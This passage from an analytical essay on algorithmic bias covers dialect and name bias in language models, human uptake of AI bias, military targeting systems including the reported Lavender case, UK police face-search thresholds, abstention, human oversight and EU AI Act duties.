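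Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed this with dialect in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave models the same content in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race. When asked to sentence a hypothetical murderer based on a text the defendant had written, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 22.8% of those who wrote in standard American English. Training on human feedback had made the models' open statements about Black people more positive but had not removed the prejudice about dialect.

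In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted tests that psychologists use on people who deny being prejudiced. They asked eight models to match words with names or terms for different groups, and found widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. When asked to choose between people, the models tended to recommend candidates with white-sounding names for supervisory jobs and candidates with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical ones. The bias was clearer when a model compared two people than when it assessed one at a time, so a company that tests its system on single applicants may miss it.

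Developers have since replaced most of these models, and newer ones may do better. However, post-training didn't prevent the bias against older candidates in Bone and colleagues' hiring experiment.

A model's bias can also spread to its users. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had volunteers classify images for an invented disease with advice from a program that made one systematic mistake. The volunteers kept making the same mistake after the advice stopped.

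*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) reports that this can happen gradually. People who glimpsed 12 faces and judged whether they were on average happy or sad answered "sad" 53% of the time. A program trained on their answers exaggerated this tendency, answering "sad" 65% of the time. New volunteers gave their own answer before seeing the program's, yet their answers drifted from about 50% "sad" to 56% over the session. In another experiment, people looked at an image generator's pictures of financial managers, most of whom were white men. Afterwards, they picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%.

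These short experiments don't show how long the effect lasts or whether it is as strong in trained professionals. But biased advice can have a large effect on decisions while people are receiving it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates. Without AI advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates about equally often, but when the advice was severely biased, they followed it in roughly 90% of cases.

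If loan officers absorb a machine's bias, they become less useful as a check on it. At first, they would correctly decide 40 of the 60 cases that the machine gets wrong. If they came to share 40 of its mistakes, appeals to them would correct only 20. The officers might also keep the bias even if the lender stopped using the machine.

### Whether there is anything to correct towards

In a 2019 essay, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan compared two studies he had worked on. In the first, he and Marianne Bertrand sent employers thousands of invented résumés and found that those with white-sounding names got 50% more calls than identical ones with Black-sounding names. This took months of work and left no obvious way to change the employers' minds. The second was the study of the health program. It required only data and statistics, and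 the researchers had a much less biased prototype soon afterwards.

Amsterdam's experience supports this argument's claim about measurement. The city ran its model on a year of old applications before it affected anyone, and journalists later repeated many of the tests. Nobody can have a caseworker decide last year's files afresh with a different nationality on each. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, told the journalists that the city had never systematically tried to correct its caseworkers' bias, and asked why people hold AI to a higher standard. But Amsterdam's experience doesn't support the claim that machine bias is easy to correct, because the city's correction failed on the next set of applicants.

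Buyl and De Bie give a more basic reason to doubt that bias can be removed, which is that correcting a model requires some idea of what an unbiased model would predict. Developers could require the model to treat similar people similarly, but an unbiased test of who is similar would already be most of a fair model. Developers can also correct only the biases they think to look for. Hilde Weerts, a researcher at Eindhoven, argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that preventing all discrimination by algorithms is almost impossible, partly because it can be established only afterwards. She argues that governments should address the causes of discrimination instead.

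The lack of an unbiased record also makes it hard to judge human deciders. If nobody knows which welfare applicants really made serious errors, nobody can show that caseworkers are fairer than the model. Some corrections don't need such a record. An employer that agrees a name should make no difference can swap the names on identical résumés and treat any change in the result as a fault. The same method can't identify bias that works through addresses or gaps in employment, because those facts might be relevant to the job and a change in the result might be justified.

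Even partial knowledge of the bias in police records helps. Suppose the records show group A's risk of offending as twice group B's. A survey can't establish exactly how many offences the police miss, but it shows that they detect between one and two times as large a share in group A as in group B. Then group A's true risk is between one and two times group B's. The police could use this range to see which of their decisions depend on an assumption about detection, which is more honest than either trusting the records or assuming the groups are equal.

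Some biases should not be removed. Waters and Honenberger, like Danks and London, use "bias" as a neutral term, but they follow the philosopher Thomas Kelly in limiting it to departures from a standard of symmetry. Models need some biases to learn. Past cases always fit more than one rule for new ones, so a model must favour some patterns over others, such as simpler ones. When data are scarce, a model with a built-in tendency can make fewer mistakes than a more flexible one that fits every chance pattern in its training data. Other biases reflect facts about the world, as when a model predicts prostate cancer only in men. A hospital is also right to treat patients unequally by giving more care to those at higher risk.

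On their account, a bias is unacceptable for one of three reasons: it makes the system misrepresent something it is supposed to represent, it allocates something unfairly, or it breaks a valid rule of reasoning. They suggest that people may still sometimes have to accept such a bias, and that an unfair inequality might be tolerable if the system benefits even those who do worst under it and nobody can build a fairer one. The lender's machine fails this test, because it leaves the 100 people with the unusual trait worse off than the loan officers did.

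Whether a bias misrepresents anything depends on how the model is used. The model that rates group A at 5% and group B at 2.5% represents detected offences accurately, so the police could reasonably use it to plan how many cells they will need next year if patrols stay the same. If they use it to decide whom to stop in the street, they are assuming it also measures offending, which they cannot check from the records.

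## Whether armed forces may impose machine errors on civilians

A person whom the police stop by mistake can usually go home afterwards, but an army that mistakes a farmer for a fighter may kill him before anybody notices the error, and any compensation then goes to his family. Civilians near a target haven't agreed to the danger and, as Simpson and Müller grant, seem to gain nothing from the attack. They usually have no vote in the country that attacks them and nobody to appeal to in time. Exposing people to new risks in order to reduce errors overall is therefore hardest to defend in war. Refusing to use the machines can also do more harm there, because each error they would have prevented may kill someone.

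A system can endanger a civilian by mistaking her for a fighter. It can also fail to detect her, so nobody takes her into account. A commander may also know she is there and attack anyway because a target next to her is important.

Under international humanitarian law, the law on how to fight wars, the principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low. An attacker who meets these conditions may lawfully kill civilians whose deaths were foreseeable.

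Unlike an autonomous weapon, a decision-support system only proposes targets or estimates harm, and a person decides. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) notes that armed forces use decision-support systems in more phases of targeting than they use autonomous weapons, but that the two can be hard to distinguish in practice.

### People misread and people unseen

*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024) describes how bias gets into these systems. An army's records, like police records, depend on where it has looked. Programmers add their own assumptions when they choose observable signs, or proxies, for things the system can't observe, such as membership of an armed group. A tool trained in the countryside may also misjudge threats in a city.

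SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025) considers which civilians AI systems might mistake for fighters. It draws partly on a workshop at which 15 experts discussed hypothetical attacks, so it identifies plausible victims but doesn't measure how often systems misidentify them. Men carrying rifles for hunting or celebrations might look like a patrol. Someone with a disability who shouts or doesn't respond to a warning might look hostile. Bruun and Bo, summarising the research on a Red Cross blog, add that a system might treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of the enemy, although migrant workers often use them.

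Systems might fail to detect other civilians. A system trained without pictures of wheelchairs may miss the people who use them, and one that estimates civilian presence from phone signals will undercount people without phones. Prewar data can also mislead, since SIPRI cites evidence that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% of a population in peacetime to as much as 30% during a conflict.

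When a system misses some civilians, it can also endanger those it detects. Suppose proportionality allows at most 20 civilian deaths in an attack that would kill 22, and the system misses three wheelchair users. The commander sees an estimate of 19 and goes ahead. All 22 die, including the 19 whom the system detected.

Armed forces have often treated "military-aged males", men of fighting age, as probable combatants. In 2012 the New York Times reported, citing American officials, that the United States in effect counted all such men in a drone strike zone as combatants unless intelligence cleared them after their deaths. Blanchard and Bruun describe this kind of assumption as a bias that predates AI, and warn that developers may build age or gender into a model as a sign of combatant status.

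Being a man of fighting age is a very weak sign that someone is a fighter. Suppose a district has 2,500 men of fighting age, of whom 100 are fighters. Treating them all as fighters would be wrong in 2,400 cases, or 96%. Adding a second sign may not help much. If 60% of the fighters and 30% of the other men use prepaid phones, flagging only the men with such phones picks out 60 fighters and 720 civilians, so 92% of the flags are still wrong.

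The same proxy can hide the mistakes it causes. If a strike kills four fighters, six male civilians and two women, an army that records every dead man as a combatant will count two civilian deaths instead of eight. This label bias would make a model tested against those records seem far more accurate about men than it is.

### Real soldiers as the standard

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealized human soldier. He reviews decades of psychological research on how badly people judge under pressure. American military cadets who had just seen pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional dress were more likely to mistake a tool for a gun. Anxious police officers made the wrong decision about whether to shoot in almost 20% of cases, nearly twice as often as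 calm ones. In a Norwegian study, 59% of severely sleep-deprived cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people nobody had positively identified as combatants.

Heller finds the same failings in real attacks. In Kabul in 2021, American forces expected a suicide attack from a particular make of car. They found such a car, disregarded signs that it was harmless and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. In 2015 they attacked a hospital in Afghanistan run by Médecins Sans Frontières. They had taken its arches, which are common in the region, as confirmation that it was a Taliban base, the same mistake as treating a prepaid phone as proof that its owner is a fighter.

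Training does little to remove such biases, so Heller thinks it is "only a matter of time" before machines obey the laws of war better than soldiers. The evidence about people is strong, but the evidence about machines is thinner, and some of it comes from civilian products. One was a program that sorted photographs of clothing and other goods about as well as people do, and another was a security scanner that recognised certain weapons with nearly 95% certainty. Image recognition has improved since, but an average score doesn't show how a weapon would respond to a kind of person it had rarely encountered, or to an enemy trying to fool it.

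Heller also argues that the law requires a machine to understand less than critics suppose. For example, the law protects an enemy who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, usually by laying down weapons and raising both hands, and a camera can detect those actions without the weapon having to infer what the person is thinking. SIPRI's experts were more doubtful, because people signal surrender differently in different cultures and surrenders are too rare to supply many training examples. They broadly agreed that an army couldn't lawfully use a weapon against people if the weapon missed local ways of surrendering.

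### The mop and the bomb

Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that the law judges attacks, not weapons. In the paper's example, an enemy command centre in a city usually has 5 to 10 civilians inside, and is important enough that up to 20 civilian deaths would be justified. A precision-guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill all the soldiers, but it is known to mistake mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols, so it would probably also shoot 3 to 5 civilians, mostly cleaners and secretaries.

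One might object that the bomb would kill these people incidentally, whereas the drone would pick them out. Wood replies that the commander, not the drone, makes the choices, and that the commander is attacking the command centre with either weapon. If the drone breaks the rule because it can't tell a cleaner from a soldier, the bomb breaks it too, since a bomb can't tell anyone apart. The duty to minimise civilian harm would then normally make using the bomb illegal.

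This is convincing when the choice is between those two weapons, because the drone kills nobody whom the bomb would have spared. But it does not cover cases where a machine kills fewer civilians and different ones. Suppose soldiers could storm the building instead. They would recognise a mop, but six civilians would die in the crossfire, compared with four if the army sent the drone. Sending the drone would save two lives overall, but a cleaner who would have survived the raid would die because the drone mistook her mop for a weapon.

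If precaution means only minimising civilian deaths, the army should still send the drone. SIPRI argues that the duty also requires attackers to consider the diversity of the civilian population, so that all groups receive equal protection. On that reading, an army that knew its drone put one group at particular risk would have to address that risk, even if fewer civilians died overall. Neither reading settles how many additional deaths an army should accept to protect groups equally.

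Wood's earlier article, *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024), explains why no single figure could certify a weapon as safe enough. A rifle that works in a forest may jam in a desert, and a trained marine will keep it working better than a novice. An anti-radiation missile homes in on the strongest source of radio waves, so it is dependable against military radar but dangerous near a civilian radar station. One should therefore ask whether a weapon is reliable for a particular task, place and set of users. The same reasoning counts against relying on one error rate for all civilians.

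In practice, Wood and the critics agree about many uses. Both would allow a weapon that attacks incoming missiles, and neither would release one where it was likely to kill civilians out of proportion to the military gain. They disagree mainly about attacks on people. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted would keep autonomous weapons out of populated areas and confine them to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Wood would allow some attacks on people, even where fighters wear no uniform, but thinks a cautiously designed program should treat everyone as a civilian until they clearly join the fighting. That would protect a hunter carrying a rifle. A machine can wait because, as Arkin points out, it doesn't need to protect itself.

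### Mistakes with a pattern

Even if soldiers and machines killed equally many civilians by mistake, a machine's mistakes might be harder to excuse because they can be easier to predict. A tired soldier who misjudges one person gives the commander little warning of the next mistake, but a commander who knows that a drone mistakenly shoots people holding mops chooses to endanger cleaners every time it flies. SIPRI concludes that armies have some legal discretion over how to identify targets, but that this discretion doesn't cover unreasonable criteria that cause foreseeable and systematic errors.

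Heller's evidence weakens the contrast between human and machine errors, because soldiers' mistakes also follow patterns. The cadets' errors affected one ethnic group more than others, and if a whole army shares a prejudice, the resulting errors are as systematic as those caused by a software fault.

Scattered mistakes aren't always better for civilians, either. A borrower needs only one of ten lenders to judge her correctly, but a civilian who passes ten armed checkpoints must be judged correctly at every one. Suppose the 1,000 people from the running example are civilians, and that any mistake is fatal. Real error rates would be far lower, but the example's rates make the effect easy to see:

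| Who guards the ten checkpoints | Killed, with the trait | Killed, without it | Total killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers whose mistakes are independent | 65% | 65% | 651 |
| A machine that always judges a person the same way | 40% | 2.2% | 60 |
| A machine whose mistakes are independent | 99% | 20% | 281 |

If the soldiers' mistakes are independent, a perfectly consistent machine is safer even for people with the unusual trait. If the machine's verdict varies with the light or the camera angle, almost everyone with the trait dies. A developer who tested the machine once on each person would find a 40% error rate whether or not its verdicts were consistent. The soldiers' row could also be wrong, because they may all share one prejudice and always misjudge the same people. In that case only 10% die, and people with the trait are again safer with the soldiers. Whether patterned mistakes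 are worse therefore depends on how often people face the same system and how consistent it is, and a single error rate doesn't measure either.

If a weapon's errors follow a stable pattern, testers can look for it before the weapon is used in war, which makes ignorance a weaker excuse. According to SIPRI, an army can breach its duty of precaution through negligence, without intending any harm. The prohibition of adverse distinction forbids discrimination by race, sex, religion and similar criteria. It clearly protects prisoners, but lawyers disagree about whether it applies to targeting. Even if it does, it would probably not help the cleaner, because her disadvantage comes from her mop and not from one of those criteria. The duty of precaution protects her better because it covers every civilian.

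### People and machines that err together

Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies to Heller that the comparison between soldiers and machines is artificial because most armed forces plan to combine them. Programmers choose what a system looks for, other people label its data, and officers act on its suggestions. An error can pass through all of these stages, so Bo thinks one should measure the mistakes that the people and machines make together. She also doubts that autonomous weapons are more accurate than soldiers, and notes that states haven't agreed on how accurate such a weapon must be.

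One of Heller's own examples, the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner, supports her. Heller, like Arkin, partly attributes the mistake to people seeing what they expected. But he also reports that the ship's computerised combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, and that the crew disregarded this. One can call that a human error that a machine would have avoided, but it was also a failure of a crew and a machine working together, as many future errors will be.

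Heller and Bo also disagree about blame. Heller sees no important difference between a death caused by a malfunctioning weapon and one caused by a soldier's honest mistake, and nobody commits a crime in either case. Bo answers that the existing gap in accountability is no reason to accept another, and that the law on war crimes should change to account for errors that result from many people's choices.

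SIPRI considers human judgement during an attack one of the most important measures against bias. But people tend to trust computers too much, especially when they are short of time, so a person who reviews each target may miss the machine's errors. Heller cites evidence that neither experience nor warnings cure this tendency, and that it gets worse as a machine becomes more accurate. Reviewers would then be least alert to the rare mistakes of a good system, which may be the ones that affect unusual people. Heller would replace human control during the attack with "meaningful human certification".

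In *On the Purpose of Meaningful Human Control of AI* (2023), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic distinguishes between the purposes of human control, which include accuracy, accountability and respect for human dignity. An officer who approves every strike may give a court somebody to hold responsible without making the strikes any more accurate. If the aim is to prevent a pattern of errors, people may achieve more before the attack, by testing the system on each group of civilians and limiting where it can operate. Bruun and Bo similarly say that users of autonomous weapons must exercise much of their control in advance. But advance testing can only catch patterns that somebody thought to test for, so a reviewer who knows the area may still notice errors that testing missed, such as a wedding party identified as a patrol.

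### Lavender

The most discussed case of AI-assisted targeting is Israel's use of the Lavender system in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it after checking a sample and finding that about 10% of the people had been marked by mistake. They alleged that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and that early in the war the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant it attacked. Acheson (2025) repeated the 20-second allegation at a United Nations event, in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*.

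The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Nobody disputes that the army uses data systems to process intelligence for targeting, and it published its own account of them in June 2024. Outsiders haven't been able to verify the alleged error rate or establish how many people died because of Lavender's mistakes.

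If the officers were right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. A reviewer who checked that a target was male, as a sign of combatant status, would have saved women whom the system had marked by mistake but couldn't have corrected its mistakes about men.

People set the alleged limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths. Those civilians would have died beside a militant whom Lavender had identified correctly, so perfect accuracy wouldn't have saved them. An army could therefore make its AI more accurate and still kill more civilians, if it used the system to attack more junior militants at home with their families.

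Even less is certain about fully autonomous weapons. Heller reports that armed forces have used weapons with an autonomous mode in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. Russia's Lancet drones and Ukraine's Punisher drones can also attack without human intervention, but as of 2023 it was unclear whether either side had used them that way, because a person normally supervises them.

### What would show that civilians are safer

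Simpson and Müller's first condition is that a weapon must expose civilians to less risk than an all-human force would. Showing that a weapon meets this condition requires comparing whole campaigns as well as single attacks. Suppose a new weapon halves civilian deaths per attack from eight to four, but the army now carries out 25 attacks instead of 10. Total civilian deaths rise from 80 to 100. Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is the related worry that, by reducing casualties, they will make it easier for democracies to go to war.

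Testers would also need separate results for each exposed group. An army could show soldiers and the machine the same recorded scenes, using cases in which investigators later established who was a civilian. To be 95% confident that a system mistakes fewer than 1 in 1,000 wheelchair users for fighters, testers would need about 3,000 independent examples with no mistakes. They would need as many again for hunters and for every other group they were worried about.

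Armed forces have the footage, test results and records of which system proposed a target, but they keep most of this secret. Outside monitors can often find out a victim's name, age and sex, but seldom whether a person or a program chose the target. No public dataset appears to combine victims' details with how the target was chosen, so nobody outside the armed forces can check whether any group of civilians is safer when programs rather than people choose targets. Even armed forces may lack the training data, which companies treat as a trade secret, although some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to it.

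Collecting better data creates its own problems for civilians. To learn how a religious minority dresses, gathers and moves, an army has to watch it. SIPRI notes that this surveillance intrudes on people's privacy. An army or a later government could also use the records to find members of the minority and attack them.

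## What can be done when bias cannot be removed

Even after an operator has tested its system and improved its data, the system may still make more mistakes about some people than about others. The operator then has eight broad options, which address different complaints. The refused borrower wants the lender to correct its decision about her. The 100 people with the unusual trait want their risk of a mistake to be closer to everyone else's. An aggregationist wants fewer than 60 mistakes in total, regardless of who suffers them.

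| Remedy | Person newly wronged | Group with more mistakes | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't use the system | Spared | Returns to its old risk | Rises from 60 to 100 |
| Confine it to cases it handles well | Spared if her kind of case is excluded | Protected if testers have found the problem | Usually falls |
| Move or separate thresholds | Some spared, others newly wronged | One kind of mistake becomes more even | Can rise or fall |
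| Pass doubtful cases to people | Spared only if the system doubts its answer | May gain least | Usually falls |
| Choose a less uneven model | May change places with someone else | Protected | Stays about the same |
| Vary models or draw lots | Gets another chance elsewhere | Gains little | Stays the same or rises slightly |
| Notice, reasons and appeal | Can have the mistake corrected | Only those who appeal gain | Falls if reviewers are good |
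| Compensation | Gets money, but the mistake stands | Gains if the cost prompts a repair | Stays the same |

### Not using the system

If the lender withdraws its machine, the loan officers go back to deciding every case. The 40 newly wronged people get correct decisions, and 80 others get wrong ones. This satisfies anyone who thinks a new system must not raise anyone's risk, but an aggregationist would consider it the worst remedy because it leads to the most wrong decisions overall.

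Withdrawal can be permanent, as with Amsterdam's welfare model, or temporary. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, reports in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that Essex Police paused its live face recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera, after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, makes a general case for not using many such systems. It examines eight systems, including COMPAS, that predict what individuals will do and base decisions on the predictions, and it finds the same weaknesses in all eight. For example, the data often record something other than what matters, the people a system is used on differ from those in its training data, and many events in a person's life are hard for anyone to predict. Since redesigning a system doesn't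 easily fix these weaknesses, the paper argues that developers should have to show that a system isn't harmful before anyone uses it.

This is a good reason to doubt a developer who promises fairness, but it doesn't show that people would decide more fairly. A judge who sets bail also predicts, often from the same poor information. The argument is stronger where an institution can avoid prediction altogether. A welfare office, for example, can check a random sample of claims. The argument applies less to software that matches faces or detects pedestrians, because its output is about the present and somebody can check it.

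### Confining the system to cases it handles well

An operator can instead measure errors for each kind of case and use the system only where it does better than people. Waymo did something similar when it kept its cars away from certain roads while it worked on known flaws. This approach lowers the risk for people whose cases the system handles and leaves it unchanged for everyone else.

The operator must keep two procedures running and needs enough test cases of each kind. If loan officers err on 10% of some kind of case, a tester would need to see the system judge 29 such cases without a mistake to be 95% confident that it errs less often than they do. A system with a true error rate of 2.2% would pass that test only about half the time, so a lender would need a larger sample to avoid excluding good uses.

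Some boundaries are also easier to defend than others. A carmaker can exclude flooded roads without treating anyone unfairly. A lender that sent one ethnic group's applications to loan officers and everyone else's to a machine would be choosing the procedure by ethnicity, which may be illegal even if the lender means to protect the group.

### Moving the threshold: UK police face searches

Many systems produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which the score leads to action. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. British police chiefs raised the threshold for their national face-search software, then reversed the decision within about a month.

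Officers use the software, made by Cognitec, to identify suspects from images such as security camera stills. It compares each image with about 19 million photographs of people in police custody and returns those that score above a threshold. A trained operator and then an investigating officer check the results. Police may treat a match only as a lead and must look for other evidence. They run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software.

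The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, describes the tests in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images, divided equally between Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches, the database held another photograph of the volunteer. In 3,914 others it didn't, so any match was false.

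| Threshold | True matches found | False matches, white | False matches, Asian | False matches, Black | False matches, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men, but the gaps were widest when ethnicity and sex were considered together. The rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but misses became uneven across groups. The software found 99.0% of the Asian men who were in the database, 90.5% of the white men and 83.0% of the Black men.

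A false match harms somebody whose custody photograph looks like the unknown person in the picture, usually a person of the same ethnicity and sex. The number of people harmed in each group therefore depends partly on whom the police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results for a threshold of 0.70 as if suspects had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as the people police arrest. Black women then made up 9% of the top false matches but only 1% of the arrests in the laboratory's figures, while white men made up 29% of the top false matches and 69% of the arrests.

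The Home Office received the first findings in March 2024, according to Jones (2026), in *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament. Drawing mainly on police chiefs' internal documents, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. According to the documents, the change greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches producing a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing investigative leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

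The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many offenders the police would have missed, because some of the lost leads would have pointed to innocent people. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed more than nine in ten false matches and lost fewer than 2% of the true ones. But most of the volunteers' photographs were clear. A blurred still from a security camera will score lower even against the right person, so a strict threshold probably loses a larger share of true matches in police searches than it did in the laboratory. To weigh the change properly, the police would have to follow up a sample of the lost leads and count how many were right.

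The Home Office and the police chiefs wouldn't tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold they now use. But the Home Office says that at the police's setting, the software finds more than 99% of people who are in the database. In the laboratory, it did so only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where at least 9.9% of searches for Black women who weren't in the database returned a false match. The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test one, so a false match is more likely at any given threshold.

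Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, but the public did not until December 2025. Even the data protection regulator, which met regularly with the Home Office and the police, heard of it only the week before issuing its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office defended the searches by saying that trained people check every match. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people police had questioned by mistake.

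The police inspectorate has since found weaknesses in those checks. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, summarises the inspectorate's findings. UK police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, which suggests that forces had not gone back to the stricter threshold. Inspectors found that some officers relied too heavily on possible matches, that police didn't always record their searches, and that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. Someone whose photograph should have been deleted can therefore still become a suspect because of a false match, and there may be no record of why.

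The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia. In November 2026 the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) called it "highly accurate and without bias" and said that forces could start using it in 2027. The Home Office's summary of the tests is more cautious, saying that some settings combine high accuracy with no significant demographic variation. The old software could have met part of that standard, since at a threshold of 0.85 its differences in false matches were also too small to be statistically significant. Whether the new software treats people more evenly will depend on which setting the police choose and whether they keep it if they start getting fewer leads.

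The police could also use separate thresholds for different groups. At a threshold of 0.75, the old software produced false matches in 2.4% of searches for white people. To get the same rate for Black people, the police would need a threshold between 0.80 and 0.85. The software would still find 97% to 99% of the Black people in the database. But an operator would have to guess a suspect's ethnicity and sex from a poor picture, and the police would be openly applying different rules to different races.

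### Passing cases to people

A system can also abstain and pass the case to a person. Sending just the 100 people with the trait to the loan officers would cut the total number of mistakes from 60 to 30, but only if the system can identify those people.

Suppose it recognises a share s of the people with the trait and also passes on a share f of everyone else. Passing on everyone with the trait would prevent 30 mistakes, because the officers' error rate for them is 10% and the machine's is 40%. Passing on all 900 others would add 70 mistakes, because the officers get 90 of them wrong and the machine only 20. The expected total is therefore

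60 − 30s + 70f

| Whom the machine passes on | Cases for the officers | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with the trait and nobody else | 100 | 30 |
| Half of those with the trait, 10% of the others | 140 | 52 |
| Half of those with the trait, 30% of the others | 320 | 66 |
| 100 people chosen at random | 100 | 64 |

So a lender that passes cases to people too readily can make more mistakes than the machine would alone. If the machine recognises only half of the people with the trait, the other half still face a 40% risk, four times their risk with the officers.

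Developers usually have a system abstain when its confidence is low, which doesn't require anyone to know about the trait. But a model that has learned a false rule about unusual cases may apply it with high confidence. Suppose the machine refers the 100 cases with the lowest confidence to the officers. Only 10 of these involve people with the trait, and they include 4 of the machine's 40 mistakes about that group. The other 90 include 15 of its 20 mistakes about everyone else. If the officers get 10% of the referred cases wrong in each group, the total number of mistakes falls from 60 to 51. The error rate is then 37% for people with the trait and 1.6% for everyone else, so the gap between the groups grows from 18 times to about 24 times.

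This happens with real models. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) tested abstention on five datasets of images and text. Abstaining raised average accuracy but often widened the gaps between groups, and some groups' accuracy fell as the model abstained more. Abstention based on confidence can therefore reduce total errors without resolving the complaint of the group that does worst. The officers' 10% is also optimistic here, because cases that confuse a machine may be harder than average for people too.

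### Whether human oversight corrects the bias

In many systems, a person makes every final decision and the machine only advises. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether this prevents discrimination. The researchers first measured about 500 people's effort on a task and their trustworthiness in a game, then used the results to train two AI advisers. One aimed only at accuracy and ended up favouring men and Germans. The other was also designed to avoid discriminating by gender or nationality.

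The researchers then asked 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking, in Italy and Germany, to choose whom to hire or lend to. Some had no AI advice, and others had advice from one of the two systems. The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Their oversight didn't prevent the discriminatory system's advice from shifting their choices against women and Italians. Choices made with the fair system's advice were less biased by gender, but the professionals' own prejudices still affected those choices.

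In later interviews, participants said that they generally put their employer's interests ahead of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that institutions should monitor the decisions that people and machines reach together, because testing the machine alone misses the bias that people add. The experiment suggests that a lender would do better to repair the AI adviser than to add a human reviewer.

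Warning reviewers about a system's bias might make them more careful. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 Americans who had no special training. They decided whether to grant parole using profiles from the COMPAS data, which the researchers had adjusted so that criminal histories and reoffending didn't differ by race or sex. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with a recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI supposedly was. The AI was simulated, its recommendations were right half the time, and the charts were based on random numbers.

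Accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and on white candidates fell from 26.6 percentage points without AI to 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with charts. The gap between men and women fell by a similar amount. Daish and colleagues conclude that the explanations made decisions fairer.

The number of decisions may explain the result instead. Somebody who makes only four decisions about each race will often do better on one race by luck, and the study counted a gap in either direction as bias. For unbiased people who are right 60% of the time, chance would produce average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points with 8, 16 and 32 decisions. The gaps in the study were no larger than these. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the differing numbers of questions didn't matter, but an experiment with equal numbers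 would be much more convincing.

### Legal duties to test and oversee

Despite this mixed evidence, human oversight is central to European law. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes systems for hiring, credit scoring and much police work as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to examine training data for bias and take steps to reduce it. Article 14 requires them to design each system so that people can understand its limits, resist relying on it too much and override it. For some uses of face recognition, two people must separately confirm a match. Gaudeul and colleagues think the oversight rules still need to be turned into practical instructions. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

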